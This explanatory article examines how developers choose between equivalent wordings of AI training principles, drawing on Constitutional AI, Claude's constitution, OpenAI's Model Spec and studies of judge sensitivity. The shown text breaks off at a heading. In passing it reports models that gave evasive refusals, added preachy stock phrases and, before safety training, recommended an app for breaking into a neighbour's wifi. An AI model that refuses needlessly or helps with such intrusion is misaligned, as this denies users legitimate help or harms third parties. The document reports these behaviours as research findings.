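# How to choose between equivalent wordings of an AI training principle when no correct answer is known

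## What a principle does in training, and why its wording has no answer key

Some developers train AI systems on written principles, which are short instructions in ordinary language, such as "choose the response that is less harmful". During training, a language model applies these principles to a draft answer or a pair of answers. The set of principles, or a longer document that does the same job, is called a constitution. Most principles can be worded in several ways that competent readers would take to mean the same thing. These equivalent wordings can still lead to different behaviour in the trained model, and the developer then has to pick one without a list of correct answers.

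In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted a rule from the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Their version required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery, cruelty and degrading treatment. They trained a language model to rewrite the rule, and it produced one that required a response to "not promote or condone" the same things. Most of the seven people who compared the two rules found no substantial shift in meaning.

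Suppose a student asks how the rack worked, and the model answers: "The rack was a wooden frame with a roller at each end. Interrogators tied the prisoner's wrists and ankles to the rollers and turned them." This answer neither promotes nor condones torture, so it satisfies the rewritten rule. But it also contains nothing against torture, so it fails the original rule if read literally. So does any answer unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, which suggests that nobody intended the literal reading. A model applying the rule, however, has only the wording to go on. As He and colleagues observe, the original wording demands explicit denunciation, while the rewritten one only prohibits affirmation.

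Real constitutions contain both kinds of wording. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) sets 75 principles drawn from a public consultation beside the 58 that the company wrote itself. The company's version favours the response that "most discourages and opposes" torture, while the public version favours the one that "least endorses" it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told VentureBeat that the company drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights because its principles "enjoy broad agreement". But the Declaration forbids torture and slavery themselves and does not cover how a text should discuss them, so whoever wrote each principle had to choose the verb.

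### How the words enter training

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, the method that made such principles common. The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage, and the principles work differently in each.

The supervised stage starts from a model that the researchers had trained only to be helpful, so it would comply with many harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, about three quarters of them machine-written. In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then append a critique request, an instruction to identify ways in which the last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. After the model writes a critique, they append a revision request, an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content,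 and the model now advises against the break-in. In this stage, a "principle" is one such pair of requests. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen pairs, drew one at random for each round, and ran four rounds per prompt. They then trained a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model from the supervised stage produces two answers to each prompt. A second model, the judge, reads the conversation, one principle drawn at random from another set of sixteen, and the two answers labelled A and B. The researchers do not ask it for an essay. They read off the log probabilities *a* and *b* that it gives to the two letters and turn them into a label:

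share for A = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If the log probability of A is higher by 1, the label for A is 0.73. These graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. A rewording can therefore change the training data by lowering the judge's confidence, even if every winner stays the same.

The researchers also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it answered. It then gave almost all the probability to one letter, and they had to limit its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent because otherwise the trained model drifted towards extreme responses. So how strongly a principle affects training depends partly on settings unrelated to its wording.

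The labels, together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, train a preference model to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well.

The exact words therefore affect training through the critique request, the revision request and the question to the judge. He and colleagues single out the critique and the judge's preference as the steps where a model has to interpret the rule. Under "minimize harm", for instance, it might count only physical injury, or also damage to someone's reputation. Later steps don't use the words directly, because the preference model learns from labels and the assistant learns from scores. For reinforcement learning, two wordings are the same principle exactly when they lead the judge to the same probabilities on every comparison, however similar or different they look.

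The rack question shows how this could happen. Suppose answer A is a plain description and answer B is the same description with a final sentence condemning torture. Under "most discourages and opposes", the judge has a clear reason to prefer B. Under "least endorses", the answers tie because neither endorses anything, so the label will depend on their other differences, such as length or tone. Over thousands of comparisons using the "discourages and opposes" wording, the assistant would probably learn to add condemnations.

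Bai and colleagues found that models they trained for too long became overly harsh, or attached stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. One of their remedies was to rewrite principles to warn against preachy or accusatory answers. Behaviour seemed to improve, but this was a qualitative impression, and they do not report the effect of the rewording alone.

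Measuring the effect of rewording a principle would have been laborious. With random draws from sixteen principles, each is used to label about 11,400 of the 182,831 comparisons, and a change to its wording affects the assistant only through those labels and any part the principle plays in the supervised stage. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *C3AI*, a framework for writing and testing constitutions, that learning how a particular framing affects the finished model generally requires training several models, which takes a great deal of time and computing power.

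Bai and colleagues state that they chose the 2022 wordings in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and that a wider set of stakeholders should redevelop them. For example, one critique request includes sexism among the faults to look for, but the matching revision request repeats nearly the same list without it. Two of the sixteen principles for the judge list the same qualities in a different order: "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" and "most harmless, helpful, and honest".

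Bai and colleagues did not have to choose between those two, because their random draw used both, and they found that mixing principles gave a more robust preference model than using a single one. Mixing is a sensible solution for near-duplicates. It works less well for the torture pair, where it would presumably produce an assistant that condemns torture only some of the time, which neither wording prescribes. Someone also still has to decide which wordings to include.

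In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind each demand. Claude models use this document to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. A sentence in the document can therefore affect training at more points than a principle could in 2022, which makes its effect harder to trace. Developers face the same question of wording when they write rubrics, the scoring criteria they give to a judge.

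### What a wording is supposed to achieve

To judge whether one wording is better than another, a developer needs a target and a criterion. The target is what the wording is supposed to achieve. The criterion is a measurable quantity for comparing candidates, such as a benchmark score or the rate of agreement with human choices. The two are easy to confuse. Training principles have at least three plausible targets, and the best wording can differ between them.

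One possible answer key is the drafter's intention, so that the best wording is the one whose verdicts match what the drafter meant. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, in the version on the company's website, calls itself a detailed description of the company's intentions for Claude. But whoever wrote "discourages and opposes" may never have considered a student's question about the rack, in which case there is no intention to match on that point. There may also be many drafters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists as authors five named people, "several Claude models, and many other contributors". Courts with a similar problem can consult records of a legislature's debates, but He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI leaves no comparable record. The explanations in the 2026 document partly fill that gap, but readers have to interpret those too.

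People's considered preferences are another possible target. Anthropic reports that the public consultation behind the 75 principles involved about 1,000 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants voted on general statements about what they wanted from a chatbot. Researchers later recast these in the form "Choose the response that...", so nobody voted on whether to use "least endorses" or "most discourages". The voting also revealed two separate opinion groups, so on some matters there may be no single public preference for a wording to express.

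The remaining candidate is good behaviour of the trained model, which many developers would say is what they ultimately care about. But people disagree about what good behaviour is when a student asks about the rack. Some want the facts and would find an added condemnation patronising. Others think an assistant that talks to millions should not describe torture neutrally. The two wordings differ on this same question, so developers cannot use good behaviour to choose between them until someone has taken a side.

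A wording that succeeds on one target may not succeed on another. Anthropic warns readers of its constitution that training does not reliably produce what the text describes. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that positively framed principles agreed better with human preferences, but their trained models were better at following negatively framed ones. If that pattern held for the torture rules, "discourage and oppose" would match people's preferences better, while the model would follow "not promote or condone" better.

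None of these targets comes with correct labels for wordings, whereas a mathematics problem has an answer that a program can check. There are also many human verdicts on responses, such as a record that most people preferred answer A to answer B, but they don't directly rate wordings. To use them to test a wording, a developer has to let a judge apply it to many pairs of responses and count how often the judge's choice matches the human one. A mismatch may come from the wording, but it may equally come from the judge's reading of it or from the human label, and the count alone doesn't show which.

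### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests distinguish reliability, which means getting the same result again, from validity, which means measuring what one intends to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable but not valid. Weighing an object of known weight would expose the error, however often repeated weighings of the same person had missed it, but nobody has a comparable reference for judging the wordings of a training principle.

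Choosing between wordings requires only a comparison, so a judge's error doesn't affect the choice if it is the same for both candidates. A scale that adds two kilos to every reading still shows which of two people is heavier. But the comparison becomes unreliable if the error differs between the wordings. For example, a judge might read demands strictly and prohibitions leniently, which would skew its comparison of "discourage and oppose" with "not promote or condone".

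*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies the distinction to testing AI agents, where the usual measure of reliability is how far several raters agree on the same outcome. In one case, a panel of raters scores conversations between an agent and simulated users, but the simulation misrepresents speakers of some dialects. Even if the raters agree perfectly, the result is "a high-reliability measurement of the wrong thing". Comparing the raters with an outside human reference helps, but Caban notes that it shows only that they are consistent with the reference, which may itself be mistaken.

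The torture rules illustrate the difference between reliability and validity. The rewriting by He and colleagues made the rules more reliable by sharply reducing disagreement about which responses comply, but they acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. A rule that counted every response as compliant would also produce no disagreement. Reliability is still worth having, since a wording on which judges split at random cannot track any target, but it does not establish validity.

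### How a criterion can presuppose its target

Because developers have no known correct wording to compare against, they use criteria that seem reasonable, and some of these criteria assume the answer they are meant to find. Philosophers disagree about whether such circularity always undermines an argument, but a wording's score on a circular criterion is weaker evidence than it appears. A criterion can be circular in three ways.

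The plainest is *success by definition*, where the developer declares the criterion to be the target. Suppose a company announces that the best wording is the one on which its judges agree most often, then reports that the wording it selected has the highest agreement. That report would be true whichever wording scored highest. A company is free to define "best" this way, as long as it does not present the score as evidence that the wording captures what the drafters meant. The criterion has become a definition if no result could have shown the top-scoring wording to be the wrong choice.

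A *shared source* means that the same model, data or authors produce both the wording and the test of it. Kyrychenko and colleagues used a language model to turn general statements into principles. They also suggest that a language model with a stated objective could pick the preferred responses where human choices are missing. Each step is reasonable alone, but if a developer used one model for both, a high rate of agreement would partly measure that model's agreement with itself, and a misunderstanding of "harm" could skew the wording and the test in the same direction.

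In a *built-in value choice*, picking or weighting the criterion already settles what the principle was supposed to settle. This is harder to notice, because the criterion may come from independent people and look neutral. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response, which tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the 2022 comparisons, they told the workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness scores between their purely helpful model and the one they had also trained to be harmless was much smaller than before. The researchers attributed this to the new instruction, but they had also switched to a different supplier of crowdworkers, which may have affected the result. Whether refusing to engage counts against an assistant is the kind of question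 a harmlessness principle is meant to answer, but the researchers had already answered it in their instructions to the raters.

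## Collecting candidate wordings and checking that they mean the same

Drafters produce several wordings of a principle without trying, and the sixteen principles that Bai and colleagues wrote contained near-duplicates. Language models can supply many more. Converting a general statement about good conduct into a form that a judge can use also produces new wordings. Any of these steps can change the meaning of the principle.

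### Paraphrases and conversions

A model can write paraphrases quickly, but someone has to read them to check that they mean the same thing. *State of What Art?* (2024), a study of how instruction wording affects test scores, used GPT-3.5 to write more than 200 paraphrases per task on average. An annotator then checked them by hand and accepted about 90 percent for one set of tasks and 84 percent for another.

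Models have improved since, but the request for a rewording can itself cause problems. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of automated text labelling, told OpenAI's o3 model to preserve the exact same task and also to improve "clarity and structure while maintaining the original meaning". These requests can conflict when the text is a principle. If a drafter left "harm" vague on purpose, a model that clarifies the word settles a question the drafter meant to leave open.

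In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had a model rewrite a safety policy by changing only its grammar, only replacing words with synonyms, or only moving its exceptions. Separating these changes let the researchers trace a later change in verdicts to the kind of rewording that caused it.

Converting items to a new format is a larger step than paraphrasing them. Kyrychenko and colleagues made conversion part of C3AI so that all their principles would share one format. They began with 495 items from sources that included earlier constitutions, Anthropic's public consultation and psychological questionnaires about values. They cut these to 185 by dropping the public constitution, which researchers had edited, and keeping only the 20 public statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement.

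The researchers then used one prompt to have a language model rewrite each item as "The assistant should...", and a second to have it turn the result into "Choose the response that...". They read all 185 principles and corrected about 21, leaving 88.5 percent unchanged. For example, they changed "Choose the response that seems like a friend" to "Choose the response that makes the assistant seem like a friend", because a response can't be a friend.

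That mistake is easy to spot because the result sounds odd, but the researchers also accepted changes of meaning that read naturally. Anthropic's principle favours the response that "most discourages and opposes" torture, and the converted version omits "most". If both answers condemn torture, the original favours the firmer one, while the converted version gives no reason to prefer either. A questionnaire item about a man who finds it important not to be humiliated became "Choose the response that never humiliates the user". The man presumably minded humiliation by anyone, whereas the principle covers only humiliation by the assistant. So although the researchers accepted 88.5 percent of the conversions, the share that kept the meaning may be lower.

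He and colleagues converted principles in the opposite direction. They recast 56 of Anthropic's principles from "Please choose the response that..." to "Your response must...", which lets a judge assess a single response. The original principle on torture doesn't favor either of two soup recipes, but both recipes fail the recast version because neither opposes torture.

### Asking people whether the meaning has changed

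The most direct test is to show people both wordings, as He and colleagues did with their seven annotators. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three researchers separately judged whether paraphrased instructions for AI agents that work with objects kept the original task. They answered yes or no before any agent had run, without being told which answer would suit the benchmark. In the final count, 319 of 328 paraphrases (97.3 percent) kept the task, and the remaining doubts concerned word choice. Raters can picture the end state of such an instruction, such as a cup on a shelf, but a principle like "Choose the response that is less harmful" has no end state to check.

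Weng and colleagues gave their raters more to look for. Three annotators compared each rewritten policy with the original on six points:

- how strongly it obliges the agent
- which behaviour it covers
- which exceptions it allows
- who has to justify themselves
- what the verdict should be in case of doubt
- how serious a risk has to be before it counts

A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. Ninety-seven percent of the rewrites that the researchers intended as equivalent passed on the first attempt.

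The researchers also tried to make some rewrites differ in meaning, for example by weakening "must not" to "should avoid". Annotators still rated 30 percent of these as unchanged on all six points, either because the model had failed to make the change or because the annotators had missed it. Rewrites meant to be faithful were only about three times as likely to get this rating, so it is useful evidence that the meaning is the same, but far from proof.

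Even the examples that Weng and colleagues class as equivalent may not mean the same. Their original clause is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." One rewrite prohibits "disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent", but a court can authorise a disclosure without the consent of the person concerned. Another rewrite puts the exception first and calls sharing "acceptable" once someone has verified the authorisation, whereas the original forbids unauthorised sharing and leaves open whether all authorised sharing is acceptable. Readers can easily miss such differences when they compare two sentences without a specific case in mind.

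### Counting edits and comparing verdicts

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It requires no human raters, and He and colleagues mention it as a possible penalty on rewritten rules. The penalty may keep an automatic rewriter close to the original text, but edit distance is a poor test of meaning. Deleting "not" from the privacy clause changes one word and reverses the rule, whereas the passive version by Weng and colleagues, "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified", keeps the meaning but rearranges most of the sentence.

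A more informative test is to apply both wordings to the same cases and count how often the verdicts match. Its first weakness is that a limited sample can miss disagreements. Even if a judge gives matching verdicts on all 300 cases in a sample, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1 percent, or about 114 of the 11,400 comparisons labelled using each principle in the 2022 training run. The 300 cases may also include no questions about torture.

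It helps to look for cases where the wordings are likely to require different behavior. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 pairs of policies and asked it for cases that comply with one and violate the other. They wanted to measure how ambiguous each policy was, but the same request can uncover differences between two wordings. The question about the rack is such a case.

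Dong and colleagues also asked their raters whether the policy permits each case and, separately, whether the policy prohibits it. For example, the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" neither prohibits nor expressly permits a student quizzing herself with AI. Asking both questions about the privacy clause could reveal the permission that the rewrite added, which asking only about violations would miss.

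A judge may also give matching verdicts because it largely ignores the wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a health-related test set, while keeping the responses fixed. The verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of cases for Google's Gemma model and 32.2 percent for Meta's Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small model wrote them, and a response can sometimes fail both a criterion and its opposite. Still, a developer should check that a judge reacts to changes that ought to matter before treating its matching verdicts as evidence that two wordings mean the same. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, their judges changed between 32 and 71 percent of their verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

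Verdicts can also differ when the meaning seems the same. Two of Anthropic's principles list helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in different orders, and Kyrychenko and colleagues kept both. For each of 300 prompts, their judge, Llama-3-8B, compared an answer from a model trained on Anthropic's principles with one from a baseline model. It preferred the trained model's answer 57.7 percent of the time under "most harmless, helpful, and honest" and 33.7 percent of the time under "the most helpful, honest, and harmless", so at least 72 of the 300 verdicts must have changed. Few people would call these two different principles, although a reader might give extra weight to whichever quality comes first.

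Equivalence has to depend on what competent readers take the wordings to require. Requiring identical verdicts on every case would rule out this pair and almost any other, and a pair that passed would produce the same training labels, leaving nothing to choose between. When a judge's verdict on a case changes with the wording, people can decide that case under each wording. If their verdicts differ too, the wordings differ in meaning, and the drafters have to decide which meaning they want. If people see no difference, the change is due to the judge and is a legitimate reason to prefer one wording. The torture rules would probably fail this check on the question about the rack.

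### Separating the effect of wording from noise

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so not every change in verdict is caused by a change in wording. This happens even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next word, because providers' systems are not perfectly repeatable.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this noise and subtracted it. Their benchmark contains 880 items from collections with human labels. Each item comes with two instruction templates that are meant to ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers tested 25 judges with both templates and also sent them identical prompts a second time. Their Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two verdicts match:

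JSS = items with matching verdicts / items compared

The effect of wording is the difference between two such scores:

ΔJSS = JSS for reworded prompts − JSS for repeated prompts

A negative value means that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does. The score does not use the human labels, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way gets a perfect 1.

| Task | Items | Average ΔJSS | Clearly larger than 0.02? |
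| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 250 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Say whether a statement is true | 250 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Pick the better of two responses | 130 | −0.045 | Not established |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | 250 | −0.034 | Not established |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated effects below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. All four averages are larger than that, but seven of the judges came from one company, and related models tend to share weaknesses. When they allowed for this, only the first two tasks clearly passed the threshold. The large effect for coherence is partly due to the five-point scale, which leaves more room for small shifts. When they reduced the ratings to high and low, the effect shrank to −0.074.

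Picking the better of two responses is closest to what a judge does in Constitutional AI. On that task, rewording changed four to five extra verdicts per hundred. The rate may be higher in training, because the benchmark includes only pairs on which human voters had a clear majority, and rewording probably changes verdicts more often when the two responses are close.

Noise can also hide an effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (a layer of software around the model) that sent the items in batches. On the coherence task, the model's agreement with itself fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and the measured effect of wording shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. When a judge gives inconsistent answers on almost a third of the items, a change of wording has less agreement left to reduce. The researchers therefore don't interpret any result where repeat agreement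 is below 0.90.

The benchmark treats its templates as equivalent. Neither people nor an independent model checked the 40 pairs for the current release. An automated check reported unanimous agreement, but the researchers disregarded it as circular because it used the program that generated the prompts. They relied instead on a check of formal features, such as whether both templates ask for the same answers in the same direction. In an earlier, withdrawn version, one template asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the paired template, and every judge looked unstable. One pair is equivalent only if the "better" response is always the "stronger" one, which a formal check can't show. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from a real difference in meaning.

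### A worked example

Suppose a developer tries two wordings of a privacy principle on 1,000 cases, and the judge's verdict changes on 90 of them, or 9 percent. When the developer repeats the first prompt, 60 verdicts change, or 6 percent. ΔJSS is then 0.91 − 0.94 = −0.03. Noise alone would produce about 60 of the 90 changes, so rewording accounts for about 30.

Similarly, Weng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on about 8 percent of cases after an equivalent rewrite, but also on 6.8 percent when they repeated the original prompt, so the difference could have been chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.7 percent of its verdicts when they repeated the prompt and 3.6 percentage points more after a rewrite, which was clear evidence that the rewrite had an effect.

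Detecting a difference of three points takes many cases. Weng and colleagues give a formula for the number needed to have an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect, at the usual 5 percent significance level. With the rates in the example, it gives:

n = (1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94) + 0.84 × √(0.09 × 0.91))² / 0.03² ≈ 554

This calculation assumes the 6 percent is known exactly. If the developer estimates it from a single repeat, and changes in one comparison are unrelated to changes in the other, the number of cases needed rises to about 1,200. With 200 cases, the same rates would give 18 changes against 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a large enough test finds no difference, the developer can choose a wording on other grounds or average over several paraphrases.

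Noise should change verdicts equally often in both directions. If 60 of the 90 changes went from "acceptable" to "violation" and 30 went the other way, the judge probably applies the second wording more strictly, and people should recheck whether the two wordings are equivalent.

Counting changed verdicts can still understate the effect on training, because the labels in the 2022 method also record the judge's confidence. Suppose a rewording raises the probability of answer A from 0.5 to 0.6 on every comparison, and the judge picks answers at random with these probabilities. Two runs with the old wording agree 50 percent of the time, and two runs with the new wording agree 52 percent of the time. A run with the old wording and a run with the new one agree 50 percent of the time. The excess disagreement is only one point, although every training label has moved by 0.1. A formula in *JudgeSense*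 implies that, for a choice between two answers, the excess equals the average squared shift in probability. An excess of three points could therefore come from a complete reversal on 3 percent of the cases or from a shift of about 0.17 on all of them. A developer who can see the judge's probabilities should compare those directly.

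## Choosing by reading the text: drafters, the public and survey panels

People usually choose between wordings by reading them and picking the one that seems best. The reader may be a drafter at the company, a member of the public or a paid survey participant, and developers now also get feedback from the model. Reading costs far less than training a model on each candidate. It also lets drafters check a text against what they meant, which they can't do with a benchmark score.

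### How Anthropic and OpenAI settle their wording

Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, is the primary author of Claude's constitution. She told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that the document is an attempt to explain to Claude "its position in the world and what matters". Carlsmith (2026), the other lead author, called the process for deciding what goes into it "pretty informal" in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, where he spoke for himself rather than for Anthropic. A very small number of people write the text with input from many colleagues, and the "final deciders" come from the company's ordinary hierarchy. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may need a more formal process as such documents gain influence.

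While writing the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Carlsmith says the company treated Claude as a collaborator and asked whether it had requests of its own. He suggested that future experiments go further by letting Claude rewrite the constitution and training a new Claude on the result.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process involving more people. Any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Revisions often start when someone notices an ambiguity because reasonable readings led to different behaviour. One of the company's published rules for good wording is that a reader should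 be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that a second reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. Another is that the Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language".

The two companies write for different readers. OpenAI says the Spec's primary audience is humans, including its own employees, users and policymakers. Askell and colleagues write mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. Drafters at the two companies could therefore choose differently between two wordings if one is easier for the public to follow and the other is more exact.

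OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used public reactions to revise the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt without reading the Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI checked whether people's preferences matched the Spec's existing intent. If so, it treated the disagreement as a wording problem, because the text had "left room for interpretation".

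The company tried two ways of writing the changes. A reasoning model proposed edits and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants', and, separately, a researcher wrote proposals after reading people's explanations. The researcher recognized that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Staff then reworked the proposals by hand during internal review. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also warns that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec, so the 80 percent figure partly reflects that model.

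None of these accounts traces a sentence from rival drafts to the published version. Anthropic does not report what the experts or the Claude models objected to, or what it changed as a result. Carlsmith says that a developer can try a wording and see what happens, but he gives no results and declines to say much about how Claude turns the text into training data. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the document is deliberately vague, which leaves a great deal to an undisclosed training process. It asks for data on how the new text changed Claude's behaviour.

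OpenAI discloses more about its edits. It announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would publish the source text and new versions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so anyone can compare a sentence before and after a change. But it also said it would no longer write a post about every update, so outsiders may see that a wording changed without learning why.

### How the public's wording changed before training

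Anthropic has been more open about the consultation behind its 75 public principles. Its *Collective Constitutional AI*, published in October 2023, describes the judgement calls one by one. Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say in AI development. Participants used Polis, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They started from 21 example statements and cast about 34 votes each.

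Moderators cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing those that were hateful, irrelevant, badly formed or duplicate. The researchers then dropped further duplicates, merged similar statements and kept only those with enough agreement in both opinion groups that Polis found. Finally, they rewrote the statements as instructions to a judge, a step that Anthropic describes as "some subjective mapping".

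Merging statements could change what participants had voted on. In one case, they had voted separately on whether the AI should avoid saying racist or sexist things, whether it should avoid encouraging racism, and whether it should avoid discriminating by race or sexual preference. The researchers combined these into one principle, under which the judge favours the response that "least encourages racism or sexism", contains the fewest racist or sexist remarks and discriminates least. None of the three statements mentioned encouraging sexism. The merger also turned prohibitions into a comparison, so if both responses are sexist, the judge favours the milder one even though both violate the original statements. Participants who supported one statement and opposed another had no chance to vote on the combination.

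Anthropic considered using a standard template in which the judge would pick the response "most consistent with" a statement, quoted exactly as people had voted on it. This would have avoided most of the editorial choices, but the researchers rejected it because it departed from the style of the constitution that they knew worked. They merged statements for a similar reason, since Anthropic's own principles were longer and denser than the public's, though they say they don't know whether this difference matters. The model was therefore trained on wording that the public hadn't voted on, and nobody tested whether the change was necessary.

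The votes don't help much in choosing between equivalent wordings either. Duplicate statements would have been the most useful, because different levels of support for two versions of the same rule would suggest that people preferred one phrasing. But moderators removed duplicates so that repeated ideas wouldn't count too heavily in training. The average participant also voted on at most an eighth of the 275 remaining statements, and Anthropic notes that some people may not have seen similar ideas from others.

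Requiring agreement from both groups probably favoured bland statements as well. Anthropic's list of public principles includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable". Hardly anyone would vote against these, but they give a judge almost no guidance. A judge told to pick the most acceptable answer about the rack still has to decide whether an acceptable answer condemns torture. OpenAI tells its drafters to avoid such agreeable language, but a vote on the text alone tends to reward it.

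Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. People who talked to both found them equally helpful and harmless, and the public version was less biased on a standard test. But only about half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlap, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of wording. Anthropic would have needed a third model, trained on the public's original statements, to learn how rewriting them changed the results.

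### Principles drawn from people's reasons

A developer can also collect people's reasons and use software to turn them into principles. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) call their version of this Grounded Constitutional AI. They argue that a person's choice between two responses is compatible with many principles. In their example, a user sends the nonsense message "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both responses admit that they don't understand it. An annotator preferred the longer response, which might suggest a principle in favour of detail. But the annotator wrote that the shorter response seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English.

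The method starts with HelpSteer2, which contains annotators' reasons for preferring one response to another, and PRISM, a survey in which people described the principles they thought AI should follow. A language model rewrites each entry as one or more general principles. Software then groups similar principles into clusters, and a language model summarises the most central principles in each cluster.

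To select among principles that came from annotators' reasons, a language model applies each one to the original pairs of responses, or marks it as irrelevant. The score is:

score = correct predictions / (relevant pairs + 9)

The added 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on 9 of 9 relevant pairs scores 0.50, while one that is right on 90 of 100 scores 0.83. Survey principles can't be tested on pairs, so the researchers rank them by how tight their clusters are, as a rough sign of consensus. The final constitution contains the top five principles from each source.

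Bell and colleagues note that the principles in a cluster tend to share an idea and differ slightly in wording. Each cluster is therefore a ready-made set of candidate wordings. The method uses a language model to write a new sentence from several of these wordings rather than comparing them, then uses scores to choose which ideas to keep.

The researchers compared their ten principles with ten from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that infers principles from people's choices without their reasons. Fifty-one people read both constitutions in full:

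| Question | Preferred grounded | Preferred inverse | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Bell and colleagues report win rates of 71 to 96 percent, excluding ties. With ties included, only about half of the participants favoured the grounded constitution on coherence and on acceptability to a diverse community.

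When another 50 people rated principles one at a time on a five-point scale, three from each constitution, the preference disappeared. Average personal agreement was 4.57 for the inverse principles and 4.44 for the grounded ones. The inverse principles scored slightly higher on all nine questions, but the gap exceeded its margin of error only for fairness and resistance to distortion.

Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, but there may be a simpler explanation. Few people would object to "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user", so it scores well alone. When all ten inverse principles appear together, readers can see that they cover style and helpfulness but not accuracy, bias or harm. Participants' comments fit this explanation. All 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. Of the 20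 answers that favoured the other constitution, five praised it as more concise or easier to interpret, which is closer to a judgement of wording.

The first survey therefore mostly measured what the constitutions covered, so it is little help in choosing between equivalent wordings, which cover the same content. The second could in principle compare wordings, but it had too few raters. Each principle received about 15 ratings, and its average clarity score had a typical margin of error of 0.6 points. Reducing that to 0.15 would take 16 times as many raters, or about 240 per wording. Showing each person both wordings side by side would take fewer, because the comparison would not be affected by some raters being more generous than others.

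The copy of the grounded constitution in the paper's appendix differs in several places from the one in the survey form. For example, a principle about informing users aims "to support versatile and beneficial usage" in one and "to empower" it in the other. The differences are small, but some participants may have rated wordings that the researchers did not use in training.

When the researchers trained a small model on each constitution, the model trained on the one readers preferred also behaved better. Harmful or violent suggestions appeared in 11 percent of its replies to 100 hostile prompts, against 37 percent for the other model. Approval of a text can therefore go together with better behaviour. But this result was easy to predict because only one constitution mentioned harm, and equivalent wordings have no such obvious difference.

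### What a reader's approval can show

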